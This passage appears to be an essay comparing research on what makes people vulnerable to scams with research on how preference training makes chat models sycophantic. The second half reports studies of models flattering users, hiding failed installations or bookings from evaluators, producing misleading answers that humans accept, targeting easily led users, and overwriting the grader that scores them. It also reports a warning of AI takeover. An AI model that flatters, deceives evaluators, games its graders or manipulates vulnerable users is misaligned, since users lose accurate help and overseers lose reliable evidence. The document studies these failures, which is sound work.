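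Self-control was the strongest overall predictor of going along with a scam in Modic's doctoral thesis, *Willing to be scammed* (2012). Modic also tested the effect of a temporary loss of self-control in an experiment with 180 people, using a mental task designed to wear self-control down, followed by a fraudulent internet auction. Modic found no evidence that lowered self-control made the offer more appealing or made people more likely to buy. A lasting lack of self-control may therefore matter even if a tiring task does not, although the task may have been too mild.

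### Does believing in love make people easier to fool?

Romance fraud depends on the victim wanting a partner, but most people who use dating sites want one too and never send a stranger money. Researchers have therefore looked at what people believe about love. Whitty's *Who can spot an online romance scam?* (2019) cites earlier work in which people who idealised romantic partners were more likely to be victims. It also summarises a 2018 study by Whitty in which victims tended to be middle-aged, well-educated women who were impulsive and had an addictive disposition.

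Whitty tested whether such characteristics make a scammer harder to recognise by showing 261 people in the UK ten genuine dating profiles and ten fake ones from a website that records known scammers. On average, people judged 13.5 of the 20 profiles correctly, compared with the 10 expected from guessing.

People who believed strongly in romantic destiny were slightly worse at recognising fake profiles. People who took longer over their decisions did better, and this effect was about twice as large. Impulsive people also did slightly better, which Whitty had not expected. If they recognise fake profiles at least as well as anyone else, their greater losses probably arise later, perhaps from how they react when a supposed lover announces an emergency. All the measures together explained 13% of the variation in scores. However, the participants had nothing to hope for from Richkid01, so the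 test could not measure how longing for a partner affects judgement.

### A questionnaire for susceptibility

Susceptibility is how likely a person is to be taken in by a given kind of appeal. Modic, Anderson and Palomäki (2018), in *We will make you like our research*, tried to measure a general form of it. They asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, 138 questions from existing questionnaires. After discarding duplicates and unusable responses, they had 779 respondents, mostly in India and the United States.

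Modic and colleagues dropped questions that did not fit well with the others, then used factor analysis, which groups questions people tend to answer alike. This left 54 questions in ten groups covering thinking ahead, need for consistency, sensation seeking, self-control, social influence, attitudes to being like other people, willingness to take financial and ethical risks, attitudes to advertising, enjoyment of thinking, and the wish to be unique. They worked out the groups from the answers of 500 respondents and found the same ten among the other 279.

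They then tested the scale on 6,609 people who answered a questionnaire advertised on the BBC Future website. The questionnaire described ten scams and asked people which they had received in the past three years, how believable each had seemed at first, whether they had responded and whether they had lost anything. Average believability, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 1.18 for emails about lottery wins and 2.56 for advertisements for suspiciously cheap flats.

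The table shows how the odds of reaching each stage change with each extra point on some of the scales, where higher scores mean greater susceptibility. An asterisk marks a result that would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no link.

| | Found a scam plausible | Responded | Lost something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social influence | 1.37* | 1.10* | 1.04 |
| Weak self-control | 1.23* | 1.02 | 1.00 |
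| Wish to be unique | 1.19* | 1.17* | 1.07* |
| Sensation seeking | 1.14* | 1.02 | 0.95 |
| Financial and ethical risk-taking | 1.10 | 1.09* | 0.98 |
| Failure to think ahead | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Had found a scam plausible | | 2.22* | 1.41* |
| Had responded to a scam | | | 11.76* |
| Nagelkerke's R² | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.31 |

Most of the model's R² of 0.31 for losses, its highest for any outcome, comes from whether people had responded to the scam, which they generally must do to lose money. With that included, only one of the ten traits, the wish to be unique, was still a statistically significant predictor of losses. The scale mainly measures who finds a dubious offer believable, and does so only modestly well, since overall scores accounted for just 5% of the variation in how plausible people found the scams.

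The questions about thinking ahead accounted for more of the variation in people's answers to the questionnaire than any other group of questions, but they predicted nothing about scams. Self-control was prominent in Modic's thesis, but in this study it predicted only whether people found a scam plausible. The BBC readers were an unusual group, since they chose to take part, 71% were men, and about three quarters had a degree.

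### Victims who know the subject

The Office of Fair Trading's report, by Exeter psychologists, also compared victims and non-victims by questionnaire. Victims found it harder to control the emotions that scam offers aroused. According to Whitty, a later article by the same psychologists reported that victims and near-victims were more affected by the large sums on offer and trusted the scammers more. The finding about large sums is better evidence for motives than a general question about money, because it concerns the attraction of the prize itself.

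Victims often knew more than average about the subject of the scam. People with experience of lawful lotteries and prize draws were more likely to fall for fake ones, and people with some knowledge of investments were more at risk from investment scams. Knowledge may make people overconfident. But people also learn about what interests them, so knowing a lot about lotteries may partly be a sign of wanting to win one.

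Victims reported putting more thought into the offers than non-victims did. The psychologists suggest this is because the scam had already drawn them in, whereas many non-victims threw the letter away after a glance. If so, the finding doesn't show that careful thought makes people easier to defraud.

Lottery and investment scams also seem to attract different people. DeLiema, Shadel and Pak cite research showing that investment fraud victims are more likely than Americans in general to be male, white, married and well off. *The Role of Cognition, Personality, and Trust in Fraud Victimization* (Judges, Gallant and colleagues, 2017) cites a study in which lottery scam victims trusted other people less than the general population did. Gullible trust is therefore a poor general explanation of why people fall for scams.

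The Exeter psychologists also ran an experiment in which they posted people a simulated prize-draw scam. An advantage over a survey is that the researchers decide who gets the letter, so they can rule out the possibility that some people respond more often only because scammers contact them more often.

Across the research, people who said they had responded to a scam before were more likely to show interest in another. The psychologists estimated that between 10% and 20% of the population is especially vulnerable, depending on the measure. These people were also open to persuasive techniques that scammers rarely used, which suggests that their vulnerability comes more from being easy to persuade in general than from being drawn to one kind of prize. They did not seem to make poor decisions in other areas, and some may have had successful careers.

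### Stress, loneliness and an unfair world

*A Moment's Notice* (Williams, Choi-Allum et al., 2022) reports a survey for AARP of 3,280 American adults, drawn from more than 9,000 who were screened. Of those surveyed, 1,085 had lost money to a scam. These victims reported an average of 4.0 stressful life events, compared with 1.9 for non-victims. They also recalled feeling stronger emotions during their encounters with fraudsters, and felt less close to their families and less supported by them.

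Losing a job could make someone easier to deceive, and it also gives them something new to want. But losing savings to fraud is stressful too and can cause a rift in a family, so some of the differences between victims and non-victims may be results of the fraud.

In *Scammed by Love*, Cole (2024) surveyed 31 American victims of romance fraud, who had lost an average of $133,647. Their average age was 52, and 22 of them had a college degree, so most did not fit the popular image of a lonely, over-trusting pensioner. The survey had no comparison group of people who had escaped such scams, so it cannot show whether loneliness raises the risk. The Office of Fair Trading's report suggests that isolation does raise it, because friends and relatives often help people keep their emotions in check.

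*Exposed to Scams* (DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues, 2025) looked at beliefs instead. The study was done for the FINRA Foundation, an American charity linked to the body that oversees stockbrokers. Of the 3,087 American adults surveyed, 19% had lost money to a scam in the previous year. DeLiema and colleagues expected people who see the world as just to be trusting and easy to cheat, but found no such link.

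People who thought the world unfair were more likely to have lost money to fraud. Among the quarter who believed this most strongly, 25% had lost money, compared with 17% of the quarter who believed it least. For the belief that one person's gain is another's loss, the figures were 25% and 14%. After the researchers adjusted for age, gender, race and income, the figures were 21% and 14% for both beliefs. People who thought the world could be both fair and unfair were less likely to have lost money.

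The researchers suggest that people who prefer simple, certain answers may fill in the gaps in a scammer's story "to make something they want to be true, feel true". If so, this habit of thought is how wanting something leaves them open to fraud. But someone who has just lost money to a scammer has good reason to think the world is unfair, and the researchers accept that the fraud may have changed their respondents' beliefs.

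### Are older people more at risk?

Judges et al. write that older adults are more at risk of consumer fraud than of any other crime. This does not show whether they are more at risk of fraud than younger adults. The investment fraud victims were older than other investors, but the romance fraud victims in Whitty's research were mostly middle-aged.

In Whitty's survey of online fraud, the odds of being a victim were about 2% higher for each extra year of age, among people with the same personality, education and online habits. A 70-year-old's odds were therefore about 1.7 times those of a 40-year-old who was otherwise similar. In practice the two would rarely be so similar, because the older people in the survey were less impulsive and did fewer of the online activities that expose people to scams. Whitty also asked about fraud at any point in people's lives, and a 70-year-old has had more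 years in which to lose money. For both reasons, the result doesn't show that the average pensioner is easier to fool than the average 40-year-old.

Declining mental abilities could explain more of the risk of fraud than age itself. Judges and colleagues surveyed 151 people in Ontario aged between 60 and 90, none with a diagnosis of cognitive impairment, and 51 of them had been defrauded. Age made no difference within this group, but victims rated their own memory, language and attention lower than non-victims did. An overall score ten points lower, on a scale from 24 to 120, went with roughly double the odds of fraud. (Judges and colleagues write that a score ten points lower made fraud about 11 times more likely, but their odds ratio of 0.93 for each point implies a doubling.) However, these were self-ratings, and losing money to a fraudster could well lower people's opinion of their own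 minds.

### Victims who don't say so

Most of these studies depend on people admitting that someone cheated them. *The Mental Health Impacts of Internet Scams* (2025), a review, attributes the persistently low reporting of romance scams partly to embarrassment. Victims in the Office of Fair Trading's research blamed themselves for being "stupid". Other victims don't yet accept that they were scammed. Some of the people Wen and colleagues interviewed kept looking for evidence that they were right after others warned them, and a survey at that point would have counted them as non-victims.

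Hidden victims distort comparisons mainly when some kinds of people keep quiet more often than others. If every kind of victim kept quiet equally often, comparisons would suffer little, because a few hidden victims barely change a large comparison group. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10% of both young and old people have lost money to fraud, but 80% of young victims admit it and only 40% of old victims do. A survey would find a rate of 8% among the young and 4% among the old, and old age would seem to protect people. AARP avoided this problem by taking its investment fraud victims from a database of known victims, though people whose losses have come to light may differ from those who keep them secret.

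Surveys also tend not to separate how easily people are fooled from how often they are targeted. Williams and colleagues found that victims had 58% more encounters with fraud than non-victims. Someone with 58% more encounters will lose money more often than an equally gullible person. Part of the gap arises because every victim has encountered fraud at least once, while some non-victims may never have. Everyone in Whitty's survey had encountered a scam, but Whitty did not count how many each person had encountered.

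The traits that studies find among victims probably also depend on how each study defines a victim, and these definitions seem to vary widely. The share of victims was 9% over a lifetime in Whitty's British survey of online fraud, but 15% in a single year in the AARP survey and 19% in the FINRA Foundation's.

### Can you cheat an honest man?

If the old saying that you can't cheat an honest man were true, all fraud victims would be trying to get something they knew they shouldn't have. The young man who tried to buy a lottery ticket for far less than it was worth fits the saying well.

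Judges and colleagues offer a partial test, because one of their questionnaires measured "honesty-humility", a trait that covers fairness, sincerity, modesty and freedom from greed. Victims scored 0.39 of a standard deviation lower than non-victims. A randomly chosen victim would score lower than a randomly chosen non-victim about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. However, answers to the questions on this trait were not very consistent with one another, and honesty-humility no longer predicted who was a victim once the researchers took mental ability into account.

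Other studies give the saying little support. Whitty's 2018 study found that romance scam victims were less kind than other people but more trustworthy. In Modic and colleagues' survey, people who were readier to take financial and ethical risks were slightly more likely to respond to a scam, but no more likely to lose anything. The saying describes one kind of con, but many frauds don't require the victim to do anything wrong. Judges and colleagues gave their participants a list that included fake charities, goods that never arrive and callers who pretend to be a grandchild in trouble. An honest person can lose money to any of these, and a kind one may be especially likely to help the supposed grandchild.

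### How much do motives add?

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When awareness is not enough*, studied how strongly a motive and several traits correlated with protective behaviour, such as not sharing personal information online, in 765 Chinese university students. A correlation of 0 means no link, and −1 would mean that protective behaviour always fell as the trait or motive rose.

| | Correlation with protective behaviour |
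|---|---|
| Poor knowledge of fraud | −0.54 |
| Deciding by intuition | −0.49 |
| Taste for financial risk | −0.23 |
| Giving in to social influence | −0.19 |
| Wanting money | −0.03 |

Wanting money was the only one of the five factors with no detectable link to taking precautions. Chen and colleagues conclude that students who take fewer precautions are not especially greedy, but know less and judge risks less carefully. However, they recruited students through class groups and personal contacts, mostly in one province, and relied on students' reports of their own behaviour, which do not show whether those students avoided fraud. To measure the desire for money, they asked, among other things, whether students were dissatisfied with their finances, which many careful people are.

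But a motive can be essential to a fraud without predicting who falls for it. Everyone who reads a fake job advertisement may want a job, including those who don't answer it. Marta's wish to retire early would hardly distinguish her from other savers. What people want affects which frauds they are likely to encounter and have a reason to consider. Among people who encounter the same fraud and want the same thing, other differences have to explain who is defrauded.

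None of these studies measured what people wanted and then tracked who lost money, so they can't settle how much motives add to predictions of who is defrauded. On the present evidence, motives add less than traits and circumstances do, and even traits and circumstances leave most of the difference between victims and non-victims unexplained. These comparisons may also understate the role of motives. If people trade more because they want to be rich, a study that treats trading as a circumstance will attribute some of the effect of that motive to trading.

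The questions may also have been too general. They were about wanting money, but the victims whom the Exeter psychologists interviewed wanted specific things, such as a little house in Scotland or help for a disabled son. A diagnosis or a redundancy can create such a want within a week. A personality questionnaire will miss it, but the fraudsters recorded this kind of detail on their open sheets.

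## How does training on ratings teach a model to say what evaluators want to hear?

In preference training, a chat model can learn from evaluators' choices what they want to hear, without the notes that fraudsters kept on what each person wanted for a closer to use. If evaluators prefer good news even slightly, the model can pick up that preference without anyone noticing.

### How a small taste becomes a strong habit

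Suppose evaluators compare a flattering answer with a candid one that is otherwise the same, and they pick the flattering one 55% of the time. With a preference this weak, an evaluator who judged 20 such pairs would typically choose flattery 11 times and candour 9 times, which nobody would find remarkable.

The formula that turns reward gaps into choices also works backwards, so it can turn this percentage into a reward gap:

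r(flattering) − r(candid) = ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20

Here r is the reward model's score, ln is the natural logarithm, and the fraction is the odds that an evaluator picks flattery.

Training then weighs this score against the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If it strikes the best possible balance, the result is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

In this formula, y is a possible answer, π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives it, and π(y) is the probability after training. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", since the probabilities must be scaled to add up to 1. The number β sets the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. When β is small, training shifts more probability toward answers with high reward.

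Suppose β is 0.05 and the starting model flatters in 10% of its answers, so the odds of flattery are 1 to 9. The reward gap divided by β is about 4, and e⁴ is about 55, so training multiplies those odds by about 55. The new odds are roughly 55 to 9, which means the trained model flatters in about 86% of its answers. The table shows how much this result depends on β.

| β | Training multiplies the odds of flattery by | Flattering answers after training |
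|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 86% |
| 0.02 | about 23,000 | over 99.9% |

The evaluators chose against their own preference 45% of the time. The reward model turns these inconsistent choices into a fixed difference in score, and training then pushes every answer toward the higher score.

The same training would amplify a preference for candour just as strongly. If evaluators picked the candid answer 55% of the time, training would cut flattery from 10% of answers to about 0.2%. Real answers also differ in more than one way. Suppose evaluators choose a correct answer over a wrong one 70% of the time when they can tell which is which. Correctness then adds about 0.85 to the reward, four times as much as flattery does, so a candid correct answer beats a flattering wrong one. But when evaluators can't tell which answer is correct, correctness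 adds nothing, and the flattering answer gets the higher reward.

### When evaluators see only part of what happened

Evaluators often can't judge a model's work accurately because the model has seen something they haven't. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what training does in that situation. In their main example, a model installs software and the evaluator reads only the log. A failed installation normally leaves an error message in the log, but the model can add a short command that discards such messages. If the log has no entry for the program, the evaluator can't tell whether the model hid a failed installation or never attempted one.

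Suppose a failure with an error message is worth −5 points to the user, a hidden failure is worth −6 because it is harder to fix, and not trying is worth 0. An evaluator who sees no log entry and thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure would rate the result at 0.1 × (−6) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.6. That is much higher than −5, so training favours hiding the error even though the user ends up worse off. Hiding the error lowers the rating only if the evaluator thinks a hidden failure is more than 83% likely, and few people are that suspicious of a log that shows no errors.

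Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Let G be the true value of what the model did and G_obs the value the evaluator infers. The overestimation error is G_obs − G when that is positive, and zero otherwise. In the example, it is −0.6 − (−6) = 5.4. A model shows deceptive inflation if, compared with the model that would truly serve the user best, it has a higher average overestimation error and looks better to evaluators.

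A model can also put too much effort into looking good, which Lang and colleagues call overjustification. They compare it to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. The supervisor no longer underestimates the student, but planning would have been a better use of the meeting.

They prove that if training settles on a model that looks better to evaluators than the truly best one but is actually worse, that model must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The difference between how good it looks and how good it is must be larger than for the best model, which is possible only if evaluators overestimate it more or underestimate it less. The proof assumes that what the evaluator sees depends only on what happened, with no randomness.

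The evaluators in this theory want working software and have no weakness for flattery. The model exploits that want by seeming to supply working software, which gains their approval. Marta was in the same position, because only the assistant had the fund's accounts and she had to rely on its answer. Lang and colleagues point out that people who use ChatGPT to search the web rate its answers without seeing everything it read. The theory assumes that evaluators don't know how often the model hides failures. An evaluator who knew this exactly could allow for it, and would judge the model correctly on average.

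### Do evaluators prefer agreement?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined real preference data to see whether people favor answers that agree with them. They first showed that five assistants of the time were sycophantic. When asked whether it was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. They then took 15,000 comparisons from a dataset that Anthropic had collected for training, and had GPT-4 label how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They used these labels in a statistical model to predict which answer people had chosen.

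Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer won, though not always the best. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, so the preference for agreement in these data was about as weak as the invented 55%. Truthful answers were also more likely to win.

Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the agreeable answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers, who had no internet access, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. Flattery can't explain their choices, because they were not the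 people who held the misconceptions. Some of them chose the false answers because they found them convincing.

Two kinds of sycophancy fell when the researchers used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, but two kinds rose during Claude 2's own reinforcement learning. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, which suggests that earlier training contributed too.

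*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study from Meta, narrows the claim further. It graded how agreeable the answers were in three preference datasets, including HH-RLHF, which Sharma and colleagues used. The last column splits the ties evenly.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Choices favouring agreement |
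|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 55% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 54% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 51% |

The first two datasets come very close to the invented example. The third would raise flattery from 10% to only about 17% at the same β. But there is nothing wrong with agreeing with someone who is right, and in these datasets the preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right. Cases where the user makes an indefensible claim about morals or relationships are a stricter test. In those cases, the preferred answer was more agreeable much more often than less agreeable in Chatbot Arena (a gap of 23 points), slightly more often in HH-RLHF (3 points), and slightly less often in Community Alignment (−2 points).

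These datasets come from different kinds of evaluators. Chatbot Arena collects votes from people who typed in their own questions, while Community Alignment recruited people in five countries for a study of differing values. It seems plausible that people are more forgiving of a model's agreement when the claim is their own. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even deserved agreement could teach a model the cruder lesson that agreeing is rewarded.

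In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) question whether preference training is the main cause of sycophancy. They ran three sycophancy tests on each of three open models after every stage of training, giving nine comparisons. The models learned to imitate example answers before they went through preference training. By the end of that earlier stage, each model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

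This is good evidence against treating human ratings as the sole source, but it doesn't rule out their influence. Existing chat models can supply the example answers, and if evaluators' tastes have already shaped those models, a new model may acquire the same habits by imitation. The three models were also small, and none was a commercial assistant that learns from the ratings of millions of users. Neither ratings nor imitation easily explains why OLMo 3 agreed with users' opinions 82% of the time after preference training and 94% after a further stage that rewards answers a computer can check.

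### Approval without correctness

Besides agreeing with evaluators, a model can win approval by getting better at making wrong answers look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two models to answer questions about long passages, each with a different reward model, and a third model to write computer programs. Then 35 experienced readers judged the answers, with three minutes for each question, and 10 students who could program judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The researchers paid them more for correct judgements.

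| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers that people accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three models. Evaluators put in no less effort after the models were trained, and those judging programs spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests. The reading models made up authoritative-looking statistics and quotations, and stopped arguing for one answer and then the other, which had made their wrong answers easier to spot. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read but still passed the few simple tests that people tried.

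These figures probably exaggerate what ordinary training does. In the reading task, the software cut the passages so short that the models couldn't have worked out the answer in almost 90% of cases. The reward models didn't see the passage, so they could judge arguments only by how good they sounded. When other researchers reran one of the reading experiments with full passages, a newer model and different prompts, training raised accuracy from about 50% to over 70%, and the reward hacking disappeared. They didn't repeat the tests on people. Wen and colleagues reply that they limited the reward model's information on purpose, to imitate judges who have no time to check a long text.

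Both sides could be right. The original experiment shows what happens when a model can't earn approval honestly and the judge can't check its answers, the situation Lang and colleagues describe. The rerun suggests that when a model can find the right answer and the judge can check it, the model will often do better by giving that answer.

### Targeting the few who can be led

Paid evaluators usually judge answers to other people's questions, and the model has no information about the evaluators, so it can learn only tricks that work on evaluators in general. When ordinary users rate answers, they have just told the model about themselves, so it can also learn to tailor its tricks to the person.

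*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a model learns from such users. Other AI models played the users and gave the ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open chat model that had already gone through safety training. They trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, collected new conversations, and repeated the cycle.

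They built four settings:

- In therapy talk, users longed to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded encouragement.
- In booking, the model's booking tool failed where users couldn't see it, and users disliked hearing about errors.
- In action advice, users were wondering whether to try something harmful, and those who tried it had a good time and then gave higher ratings.
- In political questions, users rewarded agreement with their views.

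Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. The model encouraged violence and drug use, left out the risks of actions users were considering, and agreed with extreme political opinions. It also told users that failed bookings had gone through, a conversational example of deceptive inflation.

Williams and colleagues first made every simulated user gameable, meaning that a model could get good feedback from them by harmful means. They then made only 2% of the therapy users gameable. The model learned to identify these users from what they revealed about themselves, and encouraged their harmful plans while giving everyone else sensible advice.

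A simplified calculation shows why such a small minority can matter. Suppose the 2% of users who are gameable approve only of encouragement, and the other 98% approve only of candour. A model that is candid with everyone pleases 98% of users, one that encourages everyone pleases 2%, and one that gives each group what it prefers pleases all of them. The users who would have deleted the Nigerian email do mark down falsehoods, but their ratings only teach the model not to try falsehoods on people like them.

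Standard tests mostly missed the problem. Even when all users were gameable, training often left scores on published tests of sycophancy and toxic language unchanged. When only 2% of users in therapy conversations were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original. This makes sense because the tests contained few of the cues that set off the harmful behaviour.

Williams and colleagues tried two fixes, with limited success. First, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of the total. The model's test scores improved, but it did much the same harm in therapy conversations. They also had another AI model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chat model stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of making them, which is harder to spot. For instance, it asked whether they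 really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good. Such reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at its answers, so it is weak evidence of any intention. Still, someone checking the reasoning for malice might find what looks like concern for the user.

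The experiment shows that a model can learn through training to find gameable users if they exist, but not how many real people are gameable, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would rate each answer, and they accept that the action advice setting was unrealistic. They also described many of the gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, though the results held when they left that description out.

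### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A milder case affected real users six months after that paper, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was then the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI could see by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

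OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In terms of the invented example, a small preference for flattery had been there all along, and something that outweighed it became weaker.

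Before release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of those it relied on for the decision measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. User approval is a poor check for sycophancy, since a more sycophantic model may win more approval.

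The case is the clearest sign that the mechanism matters outside the laboratory, but OpenAI changed several things at once and published no figures that would separate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from that of the other changes. It described its explanation as an early assessment, and said that users' saved memories also sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

### AI judges have tastes too

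Developers can avoid the weaknesses of human evaluators by having an AI model do the scoring, but AI judges have learned preferences of their own. In one light-hearted experiment, the open model Qwen3-8B wrote jokes and GPT-4.1 scored them. Qwen soon learned to add "bonus" jokes at the end because GPT-4.1 gave extra credit for them. When the experimenters changed the scoring instructions to put more weight on humour, the scores again rose steadily, but Qwen kept producing jokes they didn't find funny.

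The same thing can happen with facts. In *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026), an AI judge graded a small model's answers to 150 factual questions. After the model was trained on a different set of questions, the judge accepted 31.3% of its answers, up from 5.3%. A simple text search found the right answer in only 6.7% of all its answers, slightly fewer than before training. The search would miss correct answers phrased in unusual words, but that could hardly explain so large a gap.

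The instructions given to an AI judge can also lead it to favour agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an automated search to find 20 admirable values, such as empathy and social harmony, that might lead a judge to prefer sycophantic answers. They trained a small model with judges told to emphasise these values, and again with judges told to play them down. The model gave undeserved agreement about three percentage points more often when the judges emphasised the values. Values picked at random sometimes increased sycophancy and sometimes reduced it. Because the researchers searched for values likely to cause the problem, their result shows that well-meant instructions can make a model more sycophantic, not that they usually do.

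### Reward hacks that please nobody

In programming, a test often takes the place of an evaluator. According to *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, OpenAI examined part of SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming tasks, and found that 18.8% of the tasks it examined had tests for features missing from the instructions. A model trained on such tasks may have to work out what the tests check instead of following the instructions. In another experiment, a model discovered within about 100 training steps how to overwrite the function that graded it. It eventually tried this in nearly every answer, even when its solution was already correct.

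The only want involved here is the developer's wish for a program that works, but the habit may spread to settings where people do the judging. In 2026 Anthropic deliberately trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on a large and varied collection of real reward hacks. The resulting model did whatever it appeared to think would score well on the task at hand, including things that were deceptive or clearly against the user's wishes. When nothing suggested that its work would be scored, it behaved well. It also reasoned about graders and tests far more than usual.

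Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, fears that such habits could end in catastrophe. He opened a lecture series in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, as Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*. He meant that AI systems would be in charge and neither ordinary people nor even a president could stop them. In a later lecture, which Gibbs (2026) covered in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, he said that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust to what they believe the evaluator wants.

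If that is right, good test results become weaker evidence that a system is safe. A takeover would override what people want on the largest possible scale, yet the systems responsible might have gained the chance by showing evaluators what they hoped to see. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacks to help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current method has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. His warning is a judgement about future systems, which the experiments on sycophancy neither confirm nor rule out.

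### How far does the comparison with fraud hold?

Preference training most resembles a call centre in how it selects tactics. It keeps the kinds of answer that win approval, just as a call centre keeps the pitches that bring in money, whether or not anyone there knows why they work. Feedback led GPT-4o to fuel people's anger, even though no one at OpenAI decided that it should and the model needn't have aimed to.

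Personal details help in both cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a description of the user just before the question raised undeserved agreement by about seven percentage points across 14 models. Although nobody wrote the description to help a closer, it has some of the same effect as the opener's sheet.

But the man who printed the lottery ticket could never have made money by handing over a real one, while a chat model can often earn approval by being right, as the rerun of the reading experiment suggests. Pretending helps it most when the true answer is unwelcome or beyond its ability. The man also knew that the ticket was fake, whereas a model's pleasing falsehood may be an ordinary mistake that training happened to reward.

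The person persuaded and the person harmed can also be different people. The young man in the café both believed the story and lost the money. In preference training, a paid evaluator may approve a soothing answer, and the person harmed as a result may be someone like Marta, who asks a similar question months later and never rated anything.

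## What happens to people when a model tells them what they want to hear?

A model trained on people's approval may learn to flatter them, but people could enjoy the flattery without believing it. Since 2025, several research groups have tested the effects of flattery by randomly assigning people to a flattering chatbot or a less flattering one.

The best-known study, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, is about personal conflicts. Published in *Science* in March, it examines what Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms users themselves, including their actions and their views of the situation and themselves. Earlier tests mostly checked whether a model would agree with a stated claim, such as that Nice is the capital of France. A model can be socially sycophantic even while contradicting the user. If someone writes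 "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you", it rejects the statement but affirms the person.

### How often do models take the user's side?

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, on three sets of human-written text. The first contained 3,027 requests for personal advice. The second contained 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. The third contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto work for a university.

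On average, the models affirmed what users had done or planned 49% more often than people did. That gap seems to be in percentage points, because the study's chart labels each model with its difference from the rate at which people approved. People approved 39% of the time on the requests for advice, which would put the average model at about 87%. The models approved of the harmful acts 47% of the time. These rates leave out most of the answers, which were neutral or only implied approval. According to the 2025 preprint of the study, the models still approved far more often than people when the researchers counted those answers in other ways.

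The Reddit test used only posts where the forum had ruled against the writer, and the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. One writer had left bags of rubbish hanging from a branch in a park with no bins. A reader replied that visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable".

The human approval rate on these posts was 0% only because the researchers had selected posts with no approval. A model that picked a side at random would have backed the writer half the time, so the 51% alone doesn't show that models favour the user. The requests for advice are better evidence, because the researchers didn't select them for harsh replies.

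Companies have since replaced many of these models, but newer ones seem to behave similarly. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 54 models from eight companies the same opening messages about 30 decisions. Every model raised more points for the user's initial leaning than against it, and this imbalance showed no clear trend after 2024.

### Are strangers on Reddit a fair comparison?

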